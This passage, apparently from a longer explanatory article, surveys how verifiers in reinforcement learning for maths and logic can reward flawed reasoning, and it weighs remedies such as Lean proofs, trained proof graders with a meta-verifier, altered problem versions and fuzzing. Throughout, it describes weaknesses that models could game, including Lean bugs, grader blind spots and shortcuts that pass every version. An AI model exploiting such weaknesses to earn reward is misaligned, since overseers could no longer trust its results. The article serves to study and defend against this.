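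Lean has since added con-leche, a kernel with its own machine-checked proof of consistency, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The kernel was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Con-leche's creator, Breitner (2026), reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. Training could still reinforce an output that passes because it accidentally triggers a bug.

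### Checking part of an ordinary trace

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines formal proofs with reasoning in English. Each problem comes with a Lean translation and gives some premises and a statement, which the model must label true, false or unknown. The model argues in turn that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises do not settle it, then gives its final answer. The first two arguments can each include a Lean proof.

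The whole response earns a reward for the right answer and format. Each argument also earns its own reward, which affects only the tokens in that argument. For the first two arguments, this reward depends on whether the verdict is right, whether Lean accepts the proof, and whether the verdict agrees with both the proof and the final answer. If the statement is true and the model answers correctly but its proof fails, the first argument gets credit for its verdict but not for the proof or for agreement.

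Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not cover every step written in English. Under their scoring rules, a muddled argument followed by a valid Lean proof can earn full marks. Lean also cannot certify the answer "unknown", because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on six logic benchmarks:

| Setting | Accuracy |
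|---|---|
| Original problems, no further training | 80.7% |
| Problems with Lean translations | 90.0% |
| Translations and GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translations and GRPO with an outcome reward | 92.7% |
| Translations and separate rewards for each argument | 93.7% |
| Full method, including repair of failed proofs at test time | 96.5% |

The translations account for more than half of the total gain, and the separate rewards improve on ordinary GRPO by only one point. The tests favour the method because the researchers kept only problems that had a working translation and, for true and false statements, an accepted proof. The researchers measured only the answers, so it is unclear whether the English reasoning became sounder.

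### Training against a grader of whole proofs

Asking for a proof in ordinary language removes the final answer that a model could guess, but then something has to read the proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader for this purpose. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The grader learned by reinforcement learning to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. For a prediction *s′* and an expert score *s*, the main part of its reward was

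$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

This reward has the same weakness as an answer check. The grader could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the fault that justified it. (Ding and colleagues rewarded their detector for locating the error for much the same reason.) The mathematicians therefore scored the grader's critiques too, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The grader's reward became

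$$R_{\text{grader}} = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate. The quality figures come from the meta-verifier itself, so they could overstate the improvement.

The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. If its output has the right format, its reward is

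$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}},$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the grader's score and $R_{\text{self}}$ measures the accuracy of the self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns 0, but the same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24. A correct proof that the model recognizes as correct earns 1.

As the proofs improve, their errors become harder to find, so the grader needs new training examples. To label a proof automatically, Shao and colleagues generate many critiques of it and have the meta-verifier vote on whether to confirm each one that reports a fault. The proof gets the lowest score any critique gave it, provided that the meta-verifier confirms enough critiques with that score. If it confirms no reported fault, the proof gets a score of 1. They send unclear cases to experts or discard them. In the last two rounds of training,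 this process replaced human labelling.

If each critique has an independent 10% chance of finding a subtle error, the chance that 64 critiques all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. More critiques do not help with errors that the grader never detects.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It searched extensively for these proofs, revising a pool of candidates for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results, so the scores don't depend on the grader. However, the published comparisons are with other developers' models, so they don't show how much the grader contributed.

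In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 7,500 proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones, which they thought could still teach it about proof writing. In reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-20B graded its proofs against a rubric for each problem. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% with a procedure that allowed up to 2 million tokens per problem. This recipe is cheaper and fully open, but its grader stays fixed during training, and no meta-verifier checks the grader's critiques.

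### Problems on which guessing and recall fail

For tasks with short answers, the choice of problem affects how easily unsound reasoning passes. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems soundly and guesses at random on the rest. With four answer options, it guesses correctly on another 20% of problems, so half of its accepted solutions are flawed. With whole-number answers from 0 to 999, it guesses correctly on another 0.08%, and the flawed share drops to about 0.4%. Informed guesses would succeed more often than random ones. A wide range of answers also doesn't stop the model from recalling an answer. Preventing that requires problems the model has not seen.

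Developers often select problems by difficulty. Qu and colleagues removed problems that the original model solved at least 70% of the time, problems it never solved, and problems whose statement contained the answer. When a verifier checks only the final answer, favouring hard problems could increase the share of accepted solutions with flawed reasoning, because such solutions are more common on hard problems. Qu and colleagues reduced this risk by grading the proof.

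### Altered versions and related answers

A developer can also change the numbers in a problem and accept a solution only if the same method works on every version. If a shortcut has an independent 50% chance of passing each version, it passes four versions with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. This check doesn't catch a shortcut that works on all four.

Whether the versions are independent matters as much as how many there are. In the earlier example, 30% of the model's traces are sound, and the pass rate is 90% for sound traces and 20% for unsound ones. The last row below is for the case where one in five unsound traces uses a shortcut that works on every version and the other unsound traces never pass.

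| Test | Sound and accepted | Flawed and accepted | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| Four versions, unsound successes independent | 19.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Four versions, shortcut works on all or none | 19.7% | 14% | 42% |

In the last case, the extra versions increase the flawed share because they reject sound solutions that contain an occasional slip but still pass solutions that use the shortcut. Useful versions must therefore cause the model's likely shortcuts to fail. Changing the side of the square from 4 cm to 5 cm does this for the perimeter method, but changing the square's colour does not. The renaming test for train rules works because it changes the names that the listing shortcut depends on.

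A model that solves each version of a problem separately can use a different method each time. Asking for a general formula or program avoids this, because the verifier can test that one output on every version.

A similar test requires related answers to be consistent. Doubling the side of a square should quadruple its area, so the perimeter method fails because it gives 16 for a side of 4 and 32 for a side of 8. The verifier should also check at least one answer against a known value, since a model that always answers 0 would pass the consistency test. Asking for intermediate results catches some errors but not all. For example, the model that invented the division 128 / 16 still got the correct 8 teaspoons of salt.

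### Fuzzing the verifier before training

Fuzzing means running a program on many awkward inputs to find its bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* fuzzes the verifier with model-style outputs that contain planted faults. It then compares the verifier with a stricter version and examines every output that the original accepts but the stricter one rejects.

One deliberately faulty maths verifier looked for the right number anywhere in the output and accepted 83% of wrong outputs. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers more precisely reduced it to zero on the test cases. For programs, a verifier that accepted printed text as evidence passed 55% of wrong outputs. Checking returned values instead reduced this to 26%, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

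The paper also tested math-verify, an open-source answer checker. It accepted all ten outputs that mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. Accepting them is an error only if the task requires a marked final answer. A stricter checker rejected these ten and still accepted all 40 correct outputs. But it failed to parse 24 of the 100 outputs, compared with 10 for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers in other formats.

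These tests used mostly planted bugs and did not train a language model. Like the stronger unit tests for programs, they address accepted errors, not flawed positives, which are solutions with correct answers but broken reasoning. Fuzzing could help more with proof graders, and Sun and colleagues' flawed positives would make good test cases.

### Coverage, cost and remaining failures

| Remedy | Where it applies | Main cost | What can still pass |
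|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Mathematics, logic and other tasks with a precise formal statement | Translating problems, reviewing statements and securing the surrounding software | A proof of the wrong statement, or bad prose beside a valid proof |
| Trained proof grader | Proofs in ordinary language | Expert labels and many grader runs per proof | Errors that the grader consistently misses |
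| Answers that are hard to guess or recall | Problems with short answers | A steady supply of new problems | A faulty method that happens to give the right answer |
| Altered versions and related answers | Problems with values that a program can change | Several answers per problem, and lost reward when sound solutions contain slips | A shortcut that works on every version |
| Fuzzing | Any automatic verifier | Engineering work before training | With an answer checker, any correct answer reached by unsound reasoning |

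Open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, usually have no formal statement and no single correct answer, so developers still depend largely on rubrics and judge models.
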